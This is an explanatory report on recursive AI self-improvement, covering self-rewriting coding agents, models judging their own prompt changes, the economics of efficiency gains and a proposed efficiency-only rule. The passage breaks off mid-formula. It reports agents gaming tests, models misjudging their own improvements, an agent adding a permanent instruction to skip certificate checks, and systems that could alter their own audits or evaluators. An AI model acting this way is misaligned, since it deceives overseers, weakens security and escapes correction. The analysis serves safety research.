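Choosing the best of many agents by their test scores is a problem because some will have scored well partly by luck. The results on Polyglot, another coding benchmark, show how large this effect can be. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so most of the gain was real, but nearly a third of it disappeared.

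The machine also sometimes satisfied a test without doing the task.

Test scores can also undervalue a useful change. Two of the versions that led to the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only the highest scorer would have dropped them and might have missed the best agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure taken over all of an agent's descendants.

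The approach rests on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding tests also gets better at rewriting itself, which is plausible because both involve editing code. But Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out safety, a system's behaviour could get worse over successive versions while its scores improve. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change, and reported no evidence of malicious behaviour.

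### Models that judge their own changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not choose its own benchmark. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), a study from November, removed that constraint. It let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, wrote a new one, tested it in conversations it designed, and decided whether to adopt it. It could continue for up to 20 versions or declare that it had finished.

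The 54 runs used three sets of instructions. One set gave no goal, another asked the model to make itself happier, and the third asked it to create a better version of itself. Models stopped by choice in 15 of 18 runs with no goal, 9 of 18 happiness runs, and 7 of 18 improvement runs. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Both Claude models stopped in every run, usually within three versions, while GPT-4o stopped in one of nine. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still had not stopped.

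To test whether the changes in the improvement runs were real gains, Stroganov took test questions the models had used and generated new answers with the old and new prompts. The same model then judged the two answers without being told which prompt had produced each. Stroganov counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Model | Runs that stopped, out of 9 | Version at which improvement runs stopped | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
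|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1, 2, 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | None stopped | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 11 (one run) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | None stopped | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | None stopped | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Across the five models, the new prompt won 18 comparisons, the old one won 16, and 42 showed no reliable difference. Yet the models had adopted every one of these changes as an improvement. Grok-4 described adding the words "health literacy" to a list as "a genuine step forward". GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter answers from its earlier prompts.

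Even the Claude models' good results came mostly from their first prompt. Of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse, and two were indistinguishable. Claude Opus 4.5 was at least more willing than GPT-4o to discard a change, rejecting 72% of the prompts it drafted compared with GPT-4o's 4%.

A language model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time, so one conversation is weak evidence that a new prompt is better. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and explanations from the improvement runs and found none that treated a test result as possibly due to chance.

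The models' stated values were more stable than their judgement. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, and no model wrote down a goal to deceive people or gain power. But the study measured what the prompts contained, not whether the models followed them. Although GPT-4o's prompts kept changing, a judge could not reliably tell the resulting answers apart.

The study has other limits. It included only eight comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ten for Claude Opus 4.5, and the models changed only their prompts. All six models are at least a year old, and newer ones may judge themselves more accurately. The results are still a reason not to accept a system's own account of its progress without an outside test.

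### How later versions inherit flaws

A mistake in an ordinary program stays there until someone fixes it, but in a self-modifying system it can become part of the process that makes the next version. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) explain this by comparing it to evolution. The system generates different changes, an evaluator selects some of them, and later versions inherit those.

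A coding agent may find that it can finish a task by bypassing a permission check. If it keeps no record, the problem ends with that task. But if the agent gets a high score and saves the method as a reusable skill, it then bypasses the check on later tasks, with no record of why it first did so. If developers train a new model on those tasks, the habit can become part of the model's weights, and deleting the saved skill no longer removes it.

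Roesner and Kohno produced this kind of inheritance on purpose in an experiment described by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. The experiment used hyperagents, which can edit both their task-solving code and the code that improves it. Roesner and Kohno added tasks involving websites whose security certificates the agent could not verify in the normal way. A certificate lets a program confirm that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. In response, the improving part of the agent added a permanent instruction to skip the check.

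Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks unrelated to the original problem. They still did so after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tasks. One likely reason is that the clean tasks did not penalise the instruction. Under selection, a flaw that does not lower the score disappears only by accident.

Small risks add up over successive changes. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that no test detects, and nothing removes such flaws, the chance of having at least one after 80 changes is 55%. Flaws can also build on one another, as when an agent writes an inaccurate summary, derives a skill from it, and treats the skill's apparent success as evidence that the summary was right.

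Inheritance can be hard to trace. Gong and colleagues cite experiments on "subliminal learning", in which one model passed a trait to another through training data that did not visibly express it, so a reviewer reading the data would not have found it. Similar flaws in two related systems do not prove inheritance either, since both systems may have picked them up from the same source.

The evaluator may also change. If developers update an AI judge using work that the judge previously approved, its blind spots can get worse. Scores may then rise only because the standard has changed. Changes to the improver cause a related problem, because earlier safety checks covered only versions that the old improver made. Pu and colleagues add that a system able to modify its own audit or rollback procedures could make it harder for people to discover and undo mistakes.

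### Versions that arrive faster than people can judge them

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 versions in about two weeks. If one person needed a working day to review each version properly, reviewing all 80 would take 16 weeks, eight times as long as making them. The developers could make the system wait, hire more reviewers, or review less. A company racing its competitors has a strong incentive to review less.

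Most of those 80 versions were experiments that nobody used for real work, so they never needed a full review. Reviewing only the final version would save time, but the reviewer might not learn how a flaw got there. They might see a strange instruction in version 80 without knowing that it came from a faulty test in version 12, or how many other parts of the system now depend on it. Undoing the damage could mean going back to version 11 and repeating the rest.

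Changes also get harder to review as they accumulate. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make a system's internal logic too complex for people to understand. Some effects appear only after several more versions, so even a careful review when the change is made can miss them. More computing power may not shorten that wait, because people may have to see how the system behaves in real use.

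When a system improves itself faster, reviewers fall further behind, even if its changes are no riskier than before. If each version took two hours instead of four, the same reviewer would have twice as many versions to check each day. Changes that only save computation could have this effect, since they let the system produce and test more versions on the same chips.

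## How efficiency gains turn into capability gains

Using less computation for one task frees chips for others. A laboratory with 30,000 chips might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher on 10,000 of them, use another 10,000 for experiments, and train its next model on the rest. If a rewrite of the low-level code halves the computation each copy needs, one chip can run two copies. This is purely an efficiency gain, but it leaves the laboratory with 5,000 spare chips.

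### Four ways to spend a saving

The laboratory could use the spare chips to run another 10,000 copies, or keep the number at 10,000 and let each copy generate twice as many tokens on every problem. It could also run 50% more experiments, or give its next model 50% more training compute. Even if it sold the spare capacity to customers, it could use the money to buy more chips, so the saving would add nothing only if the chips stood idle.

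That is unlikely while chips are scarce. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that demand for OpenAI's models is growing faster than the company's capacity, and that its efficiency work aims mainly to serve more tokens with the same hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did part of this work on itself. It rewrote low-level code that runs on the chips, which helped cut the cost of serving users by 20%. It also ran hundreds of experiments on its draft model, a smaller model that predicts several tokens ahead for the main model to check. The better draft model made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains are independent, the same chips can now produce about 44% more tokens.

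*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not say how much of that growth came from compute freed by efficiency gains.

The simplest way to use more efficient inference is to run more copies of a model. Halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number that fit on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI did all AI research, efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But extra copies help only with work that the copies can do. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's chips could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000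 to 300 million, but noted that there were many tasks these workers could not do with any amount of inference compute.

Longer reasoning can let a model solve some of those harder tasks. OpenAI reports that all three GPT-5.6 models got much better at ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when they reasoned for longer. This makes it hard to say what a system can do without specifying how much it reasons. Suppose a company spends up to $10 on each problem, and a certain problem takes $15 worth of reasoning. If the cost of reasoning halves, the same model can solve the problem for $7.50. Its weights have not changed, and it could have solved the problem before with a budget of $15, but the company's system can now solve a problem that used to exceed its $10 limit.

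Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. At that ratio, halving the compute needed for experiments would free nine times as much as halving the compute needed for final runs. The benefit could be short-lived if experiments have to grow with the models, because a laboratory that used the freed compute to train a larger model might then run no more experiments than before.

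Efficiency gains turn into capability gains most directly when they allow a larger effective training run. For this reason, Eth and Davidson call the distinction between efficiency and capability "fuzzy". Their example is GPT-3, which was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2's output was largely babble, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code. A laboratory that makes training more efficient can get a similar improvement without buying more chips.

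*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of more efficient training. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, and the "performance effect" is that a given budget buys better performance. Suppose only the company with the most chips can train a model with some dangerous ability. After further efficiency gains, a company with a moderate budget can train such a model too, but by then the company with the most chips can train a considerably better one.

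Reducing the compute needed to run a model can also reduce the compute needed to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed, so a model that needs less compute to run can make more attempts on the same chips.

Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected imply that doubling training efficiency yields a better model that helps research about as much as running two to four times as many copies of the old model. This estimate is very rough because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. It also assumes that enough copies of a weaker model can replace a stronger one.

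### A model that keeps the two apart

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, rejects the assumption that greater numbers can always make up for lower ability in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026. If that assumption were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The growth model with a single number, *r*, has this implication because it adds efficiency and capability together, whereas Tadepalli separates them.

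In Tadepalli's model, AI can do some of the tasks in AI research, and only people can do the rest. Capability, *α*, is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency, *ν*, is the output that one unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. The laboratory has a fixed amount of inference compute and a fixed number of human researchers, *L*. Multiplying *ν* by the amount of inference compute gives *X*, the size of the AI workforce, measured in human researchers.

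The tasks are complements, which means that doing a lot of one cannot fully make up for doing too little of another. If a team writes code for experiments a thousand times faster, someone still has to choose the experiments. A parameter *σ*, between 0 and 1, measures how easily tasks can replace one another. With *σ* = 0.5, the total amount of research is

*R* = 1 / (*α*²/*X* + (1 − *α*)²/*L*)

Suppose that the laboratory with 10,000 copies also has 1,000 human researchers, that each copy is as productive as one person on the tasks it can do, and that AI can do half of all research tasks. *R* is then about 3,600, so the laboratory does as much research as 3,600 people would without AI. If the cost of each copy halves, the laboratory can run 20,000 copies, but doubling the AI workforce raises *R* by only 5%, to about 3,800.

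The same saving is worth much more when AI can do more of the tasks:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Research with 10,000 copies | Research with 20,000 copies | Gain from the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,600 | 3,800 | 5% |
| 75% | 8,400 | 11,000 | 31% |
| 90% | 11,000 | 19,800 | 80% |
| 99% | 11,000 | 21,000 | 91% |

In the top row, the 1,000 people are the bottleneck. With an unlimited number of copies, *α*²/*X* would fall to zero and *R* would reach *L*/(1 − *α*)², or 4,000. No efficiency gain can take the laboratory past that level while half of the tasks need a person. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the activities that do not get more productive come to limit the whole.

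The gains from greater capability are limited instead by the number of copies, which only efficiency can increase. With 10,000 copies, raising the share of tasks that AI can do from 90% to 99% adds little, because the laboratory still has the equivalent of only 11,000 researchers. Copies that work on a newly automated task have to be taken from other tasks. Once AI can do more than about 91% of the tasks, there are too few copies to do them all, so people go back to helping with work that AI could do.

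### Two conditions for an explosion

To find out whether progress would keep accelerating, Tadepalli adds an equation for the level of AI technology, *A*, in the same form that Chan and colleagues use:

d*A*/d*t* = *δR*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

As before, *λ* allows for researchers duplicating one another's work and *β* for ideas getting harder to find, while *δ* is a constant. Each 1% rise in *A* makes AI *η*% more efficient and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by *μ*%.

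Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, which is proportional to *R*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. When the AI workforce is the limit, *R* eventually grows in proportion to *A*^*η*, and the growth rate rises only if *λη* is greater than *β*. When the human-only tasks are the limit, *R* grows in proportion to *A*^(*μ*/(1 − *σ*)), and the growth rate rises only if *λμ* is greater than (1 − *σ*)*β*. In the long run, *R* follows whichever limit rises more slowly. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both of these returns to be above 1:

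efficiency returns = *λη*/*β*

capability returns = *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*)

Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by tasks only humans can do doubles for the same increase in research. If either number is below 1, progress eventually slows, however high the other is.

In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only humans can do can keep shrinking towards zero but never reaches it, and whether an explosion happens depends on how fast that share shrinks. Eth and Davidson start from the point where AI already does everything, so their result is hard to apply to the years before that. Tadepalli's conditions use trends that researchers can measure now, but the model is unsuited to a world where AI does all AI research.

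### Estimating efficiency returns

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, using staff numbers at leading AI companies as a proxy for research input. Staff numbers have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a continuous growth rate of 0.86. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.92, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

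The 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements that differ widely. The last column of this table shows what efficiency returns would be if each measurement were the only one:

| Measurement | Growth rate per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
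| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on the size of the training run | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The top measurement gets the most weight because it covers inference efficiency, which the model takes as an input. Inference efficiency determines how many copies of an AI the chips can run. The measurement is based on the prices of a small set of AI models between April 2024 and November 2025, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The other three span about a decade, but they measure training efficiency.

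The lowest figure, 0.10, comes from an experiment in which researchers retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more in larger training runs produced all of that gain except a factor of about 2.6. Some past efficiency gains therefore depended on growth in computing power, and that growth would stop in a software intelligence explosion. A company that already has enormous computing power might still find such gains, so 0.10 is probably too pessimistic.

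The result also depends on what counts as research input. If research input includes the chips used for experiments as well as staff, its growth rate rises to about 1.15 and efficiency returns fall to 0.8.

### Estimating capability returns

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic's index of its own work covers 378 task categories, but the company has released only the totals.

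Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. An estimated 46% of that growth comes from better software and the rest from larger training runs. Tadepalli counts only the software share, because an explosion would have to happen without larger training runs.

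The next step is to convert task lengths into a share of research work. Tadepalli used 96 tasks that METR had timed skilled people doing, and estimated how quickly the share of working hours falls as tasks get longer. Among long tasks, each doubling of length leaves about 40% as many hours in tasks longer than that. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore automates about 60% of the work that remains. The exponent for this decline is 1.31. With *σ* = 0.61, a value from an economic model of automation, capability returns are

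(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli's figure is 3.45, which differs slightly because the inputs above are rounded. Doubling cumulative research would raise the ceiling set by human-only tasks about 11-fold but make AI only about 2.1 times as efficient.

The capability estimate is also weakly supported. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours and none took more than 18.5, whereas research projects can last for months. If Tadepalli had fitted the decline to tasks longer than one hour instead of four, the exponent would have been 0.52 and capability returns would have been about 1.4. No one has measured *σ* for AI research, and setting it to zero also lowers capability returns to about 1.4. With both changes, capability returns fall to 0.5, which is too low for an explosion.

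### How often both conditions hold

To account for this uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Efficiency returns were between 0.45 and 2.52 in 95% of them, and capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. The median for capability returns was 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for several inputs extended further in the direction that lowers returns than in the direction that raises them.

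Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. In another 37% only the efficiency return fell short, in 7% only the capability return did, and in 7% both did. The 49% depends on how Tadepalli chose the ranges and weighted the evidence, and Tadepalli states that it is not the probability of an explosion. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

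Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. This result is more robust than the 49% figure because both estimates have the same divisor, the growth in research input. An error in that number would change both returns by the same proportion, so the lower one would stay lower.

Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. By their rough calculation, this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the feedback is still too weak, though it seems to be getting stronger. This is compatible with Tadepalli's results, which concern where the trends lead in the long run.

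Efficiency gains may also run out sooner in some areas than in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making inference faster, and less with new architectures. Amdahl's law also applies: if a system has two necessary parts that use the same amount of compute, cutting one part's use by a factor of 100 reduces the total by just under half. Low-level code has a limit as well. If it already uses half of what a chip can do, no rewrite can more than double its speed. Either limit would turn an acceleration into what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

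They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Faster AI research might produce systems that are extraordinary at coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, while other abilities lag because training data is scarce. An efficiency gain can therefore produce a large capability gain in one area and a small one in another.

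### What this implies for an efficiency-only rule

Tadepalli does not discuss limits on how AI systems modify themselves, so applying the model to such a limit requires some inference. One inference in favour of the limit is that progress would not keep accelerating if AI systems could only make themselves more efficient and nobody improved their capability in any other way. The laboratory in the example could run billions of copies and still do no more research than 4,000 people. That would be a large gain, but it would remain a one-time gain only if the laboratory did not use its spare chips to train a more capable model.

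The other inference is less reassuring. Companies are already improving capability quickly, with people and AI working together. If capability returns are well above 1 and efficiency returns are close to 1, efficiency is what limits an explosion. A rule that let AI systems work on efficiency while people continued to improve capability could then remove that limit. The table of the laboratory's output shows the effect on a small scale. Halving the cost of each copy adds 5% to research when AI can do half of the tasks, and 80% when it can do nine tenths of them. An efficiency gain that looked minor when a company adopted the rule could therefore matter far more a few years later.

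Tadepalli suggests nearly the opposite of an efficiency-only rule, a cap on efficiency returns. In the model, holding them at or below 1 would prevent an explosion, however fast capability improved. At the central estimate, this would require lowering them by about 6%. Preventing an explosion by slowing capability instead would require lowering capability returns by about 71%, or by half at the median of the simulations. The 6% figure is much less certain than it looks, because if efficiency returns were really 2.5, the cap would have to lower them by 60%.

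In the model, efficiency and capability both depend on the same level of technology and rise together in fixed proportions. A rule that steered research towards efficiency would change those proportions, so the model cannot show its effect. If the rule drew enough effort away from capability, the human-only tasks could become the limit on progress instead, and the rule would slow progress. At the central estimates, capability returns would have to fall by more than two thirds for this to happen.

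Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computation used for experiments and training. Whitfill and Wu could not determine whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it cannot, most of the laboratory's 10,000 additional copies would be waiting for chips to test their ideas on, and the model would overstate the value of running them. The laboratory might then do better to use the 5,000 spare chips for experiments.

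Tadepalli's "efficiency" includes doing a task better with the same amount of computation, even when that means the AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions. A rule that only let an AI reduce the computation needed for its existing behaviour would forbid that kind of improvement. The measurements behind the 1.07 also include new models that match an old model's score at a lower cost. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, performs as well as GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price, but it is a different model and may behave differently in ways the benchmarks don't measure. Under a rule that required behaviour to stay the same, efficiency might grow more slowly than 2.5-fold a year, but none of the four measurements shows how much more slowly.

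## The case for limiting self-modification to efficiency

No single author seems to have made the whole case for letting AI systems modify themselves only to save computation, but several have made parts of it, often for reasons that have little to do with safety. A survey of the field by Chen and colleagues sorts self-improvement by what improves and by how much people supervise it, and neither criterion separates gains in efficiency from gains in capability.

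### Efficiency as a way to compete

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in 2026. It wants AI systems that improve themselves with as few trials as possible, for economic and political reasons. Japan has strong scientists and engineers but far fewer chips than the largest AI companies, so Sakana calls compute-efficient self-improvement "not a preference but a structural necessity". If this works, countries and institutions without enormous data centres could build the AI they need.

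Sakana makes the search for improvements more efficient but doesn't limit what the search may find. ShinkaEvolve, its system for evolving computer programs, solved hard optimisation problems with 150 samples. A system that found a better architecture in 150 attempts instead of 15,000 would still have made a capability gain. The company says it wants "exponentially improving AI", which an efficiency-only rule would forbid.

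Sakana treats safety as a separate matter and does not argue that efficient self-improvement is safer. In two years of building self-improving systems, it has seen self-modifications that passed benchmarks and then failed in real use, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints. It responds by publishing its results, including negative ones, and designing safeguards that people can verify. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* calls Sakana's plan a strategic bet, because nobody has shown that self-improving systems can make up for a shortage of chips.

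### Small changes and stable goals

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) makes an argument more closely related to safety, distinguishing two styles of self-improvement. In the "evolutionary" style, an AI improves gradually by learning, getting more computing resources and upgrading its modules. In the "revolutionary" style, it changes its architecture, goal system or main algorithm. Turchin expects AI systems to favour the evolutionary style because small, low-level changes are more likely to leave their goals intact. A system under threat or short of time might still risk revolutionary changes.

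This is a prediction about how an AI would protect its own goals, and it applies equally to an AI with bad goals. Turchin's low-level changes also include learning and acquiring hardware, which can add new abilities. Turchin also thinks small gains can be dangerous. The paper lists about 30 kinds of improvement, some of them revolutionary. If each one only doubled performance and the gains multiplied, the total improvement would be 2³⁰, or about a billion times. That figure leaves out any further gains from recursion, but it assumes the 30 gains are independent, which is doubtful.

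Turchin suggests one measure that resembles an efficiency rule. Developers could allow the low-level changes that machine learning needs but deny the AI access to its source code and to knowledge about its design. This would restrict changes by how deep they are, so it could still allow a shallow change that adds an ability, such as a new tool.

The closest thing to an explicit comparison of risks is in *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs*, where Pope tentatively argues that letting AI systems improve training data is riskier than letting them improve training algorithms. This is because models get most of their behaviour from data, while most improvements to algorithms so far seem "value neutral". For example, an LSTM may be worse than a transformer at learning from examples in its prompt, but nobody would expect it to be more hostile to users.

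A flaw in one model can pass to the next through training data and grow. Suppose a model with a slight prejudice against some group is used to remove implausible statements from the next model's training data. It rates favourable statements about that group as less plausible and deletes more of them. The next model learns a stronger prejudice and then filters the training data for its own successor.

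Pope's distinction does not match the one between efficiency and capability. A company can use a value-neutral improvement in training to build a much more capable model. Some efficiency gains also come from the training data. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on a large model's outputs, which is riskier by Pope's argument.

### Systems with parts they cannot rewrite

Researchers have also designed self-improving systems with deliberate limits. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that starts with a small amount of human-written code and writes the rest as it gains experience. A prototype learned to hold real-time conversations with people by observing them. The system's designers set its goals and constraints, and its resources limit what it can compute. It can never rewrite the part that manages its motivations,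 because doing so might let it escape those constraints.

Within these limits, the system is supposed to learn new skills in environments its designers did not foresee. The limits therefore protect its goals without restricting growth in its capability.

Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) warn in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, a successor to this work, that a proof of safety is only as good as the goal people specified. They propose teaching a system gradually and testing how well it understands what it has learned. The system also has built-in drives that it cannot delete, though they concede that careful programming cannot stop it from bypassing a drive by altering its own hardware. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) describes the related research project, in which a system makes very small, reversible additions to itself and tests them over time.

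### The proposal as a constrained problem

An efficiency-only rule can combine these ideas, but the result is stricter than anything their authors proposed, and the version below is a reconstruction. Let *M*₀ be a system that people have tested and approved, and let *M* be a modified version of it. The system may look for the *M* that minimises

*C*(*M*)

subject to four conditions:

*D*(*M*, *M*₀) ≤ *ε*

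*Sⱼ*(*M*) ≥ *Sⱼ*(*M*₀) for every safety test *j*

*K*(*M*) ≤ *K*ₘₐₓ

*T*(*M*) ≤ *B*

*C* is the computation that a system uses on a fixed set of tasks. *D* is the share of its answers that differ from those of *M*₀ in a way that matters, and *ε* is the tolerance. *S* is a score on a safety test. *K* is a score on tests of abilities that people want to limit, such as hacking, and *K*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling. *T* is the total computation that the system uses, including its search for savings, and *B* is the cap. The system must also be unable to edit the evaluator, the stored copy of *M*₀, or the limits themselves.

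The safety condition is needed because a system can behave almost exactly like *M*₀ and still be less safe. Suppose that *M*₀ includes a filter that reads every answer and blocks harmful ones. The filter uses 10% of the computation and blocks one answer in 1,000. Removing it would save that 10% and change only 0.1% of the answers, well within a tolerance of 0.5%. Safety checks use computation, so a search for savings is likely to find changes like this one.

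The ceiling on capability also guards against gains that comparing answers can miss. The evaluator can compare only a sample of answers, and a modified system could match *M*₀ on all of them while gaining an ability that the sample did not test. More efficient reasoning can also let the system solve harder problems with the same amount of computation, so the evaluator has to run the capability tests with as much computation as the system will have in use.

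*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) offers a more theoretical reason for a ceiling. It considers the family of all models that an agent could turn itself into. Statistical guarantees that good results on known examples will carry over to new ones hold only if this family has limited capacity, meaning that it can fit only a limited variety of patterns. This capacity differs from the range of tasks that a system can do, so capability tests measure it only indirectly. The paper finds that changing what the model can represent enlarges the family, while changing the machine it runs on, such as its memory, mostly does not. This favours rewriting low-level code over redesigning the model.

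The rule about the evaluator follows a principle in the robotics survey by Luo and colleagues, that no changeable part of a system should both propose a change and judge it. But locking the evaluator does not make it accurate. In SEAR, one of the robot systems they cover, a saved verifier was wrong about 91% of the later attempts it passed. People would have to check and revise the evaluator from time to time, outside the loop.

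### One round of the loop

Gong and colleagues divide a round of self-improvement into generating candidates, selecting among them and committing to one. Suppose *M*₀ answers a million questions a day, *ε* is 0.5%, and the evaluator rejects any change that saves less than 5%.

The improver first copies the system into an isolated environment. It would need a copy anyway, because a program that edits its own running code can crash. It finds that the chips sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory, so it rewrites the low-level code to fetch data less often. The computation it uses for this counts towards the cap.

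The improver hands over the finished copy and has no further part in the decision. The evaluator runs the copy and *M*₀ on questions that the improver has not seen, counts the operations and compares the answers. It also runs the safety and capability tests. Suppose the copy uses 20% less computation, differs on 0.3% of the answers and passes everything else. A separate release program then switches users to the new version, stores the old one and records the change.

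The old version has to keep running until the evaluator has finished testing the new one. If the system switches first and tests afterwards, people use an unchecked version until the tests finish. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) calls this period the "uncertified window" in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Waiting for the tests delays the efficiency gain only briefly.

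In the next round, the improver may run on the more efficient version and try 25% more changes with the same amount of computation, so the process is still recursive.

### Measuring the saving

The first argument for the rule is that the computing resources a program uses are easy to measure. This is largely true, and it is an advantage over other kinds of improvement. According to a chess programmer whom Turchin consulted, confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games against the old version. A 1% cut in the number of operations can show up in a single run, because a computer can count them exactly.

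A measured efficiency gain can still be misleading. A system could store the answers to common test questions and look them up, which would greatly reduce the computation it uses on the test but not elsewhere. Computation per token is also an incomplete measure, because a model that uses half as much per token but writes three times as many tokens needs 50% more computation for each answer. The evaluator therefore has to use new questions and count all the computation used to finish a task, including failed attempts and calls to other programs.

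The amount of computation used by the search also matters. If an answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, a 20% reduction saves 4 × 10¹³. If the search used 4 × 10²² operations, it would take a billion answers to save that many, or nearly three years at a million answers a day.

### The old system as the standard

A developer can check that a model has stayed the same by running the old version and comparing the answers. This doesn't require deciding what a wise answer is, as testing whether the model has become wiser would. The evaluator can therefore make any number of test cases without asking people to mark the answers. PowerPlay, an early design that Gong and colleagues mention, used a similar standard by requiring the system to keep its solutions to old problems as it set itself new ones.

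Comparison with *M*₀ would also catch a failure that Moser and colleagues describe, in which an agent gets faster at some problems but loses the ability to solve others, and a time limit hides the loss. The evaluator would detect the missing answers if it gave *M*₀ enough time to produce them.

But the old system's mistakes become part of the standard. If *M*₀ gives a wrong drug dose, a modified version must repeat the error to pass. Steunebrink and colleagues' complaint about proofs applies here too, because even a perfect check preserves any flaws in the standard it checks against.

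Language models' answers also vary from one run to the next. If *M*₀ gives different answers on 3% of questions when run twice, even an exact copy would fail a test that allowed differences on only 0.5%. The evaluator can avoid this problem by giving both versions the same random numbers, or by comparing the probabilities they assign to each token.

Long tasks are harder to evaluate. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to finish a job, and a modification has a 0.5% chance of altering each step, independently of the others. The chance that at least one step changes is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Many altered steps would not affect the result, but a tolerance that is strict for single answers may be loose for an agent. The evaluator would therefore have to compare whole tasks.

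### Undoing a change

If a change turns out badly, people can restore the version of the software they stored, but Luo and colleagues point out that a rollback restores only the state of the computer. It does not repair what a robot has broken or recall an email an agent has sent, so they want limits on trials to be in place before a system adopts a change.

One advantage of efficiency changes is that an evaluator can compare the system before and after the change on stored questions before anyone relies on the new answers. A robot with a new skill, by contrast, eventually has to try it on real objects. The advantage is smaller for agents whose work depends on how people and websites respond.

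A small edit can also have large effects. Deleting one line of code may remove the filter in the earlier example. Someone can undo the deletion only if they notice it, and undoing it gets harder once later versions build on it.

### Where the savings go

The weakest premise is that nobody will use the saved computation to do more work. A fixed cap on computation does not prevent this, because a more efficient system can do more under the same cap.

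To hold output steady, the cap would have to fall with the cost:

*Bₜ* = *B*₀ × *C*(*Mₜ*) / *C*(*M*₀)

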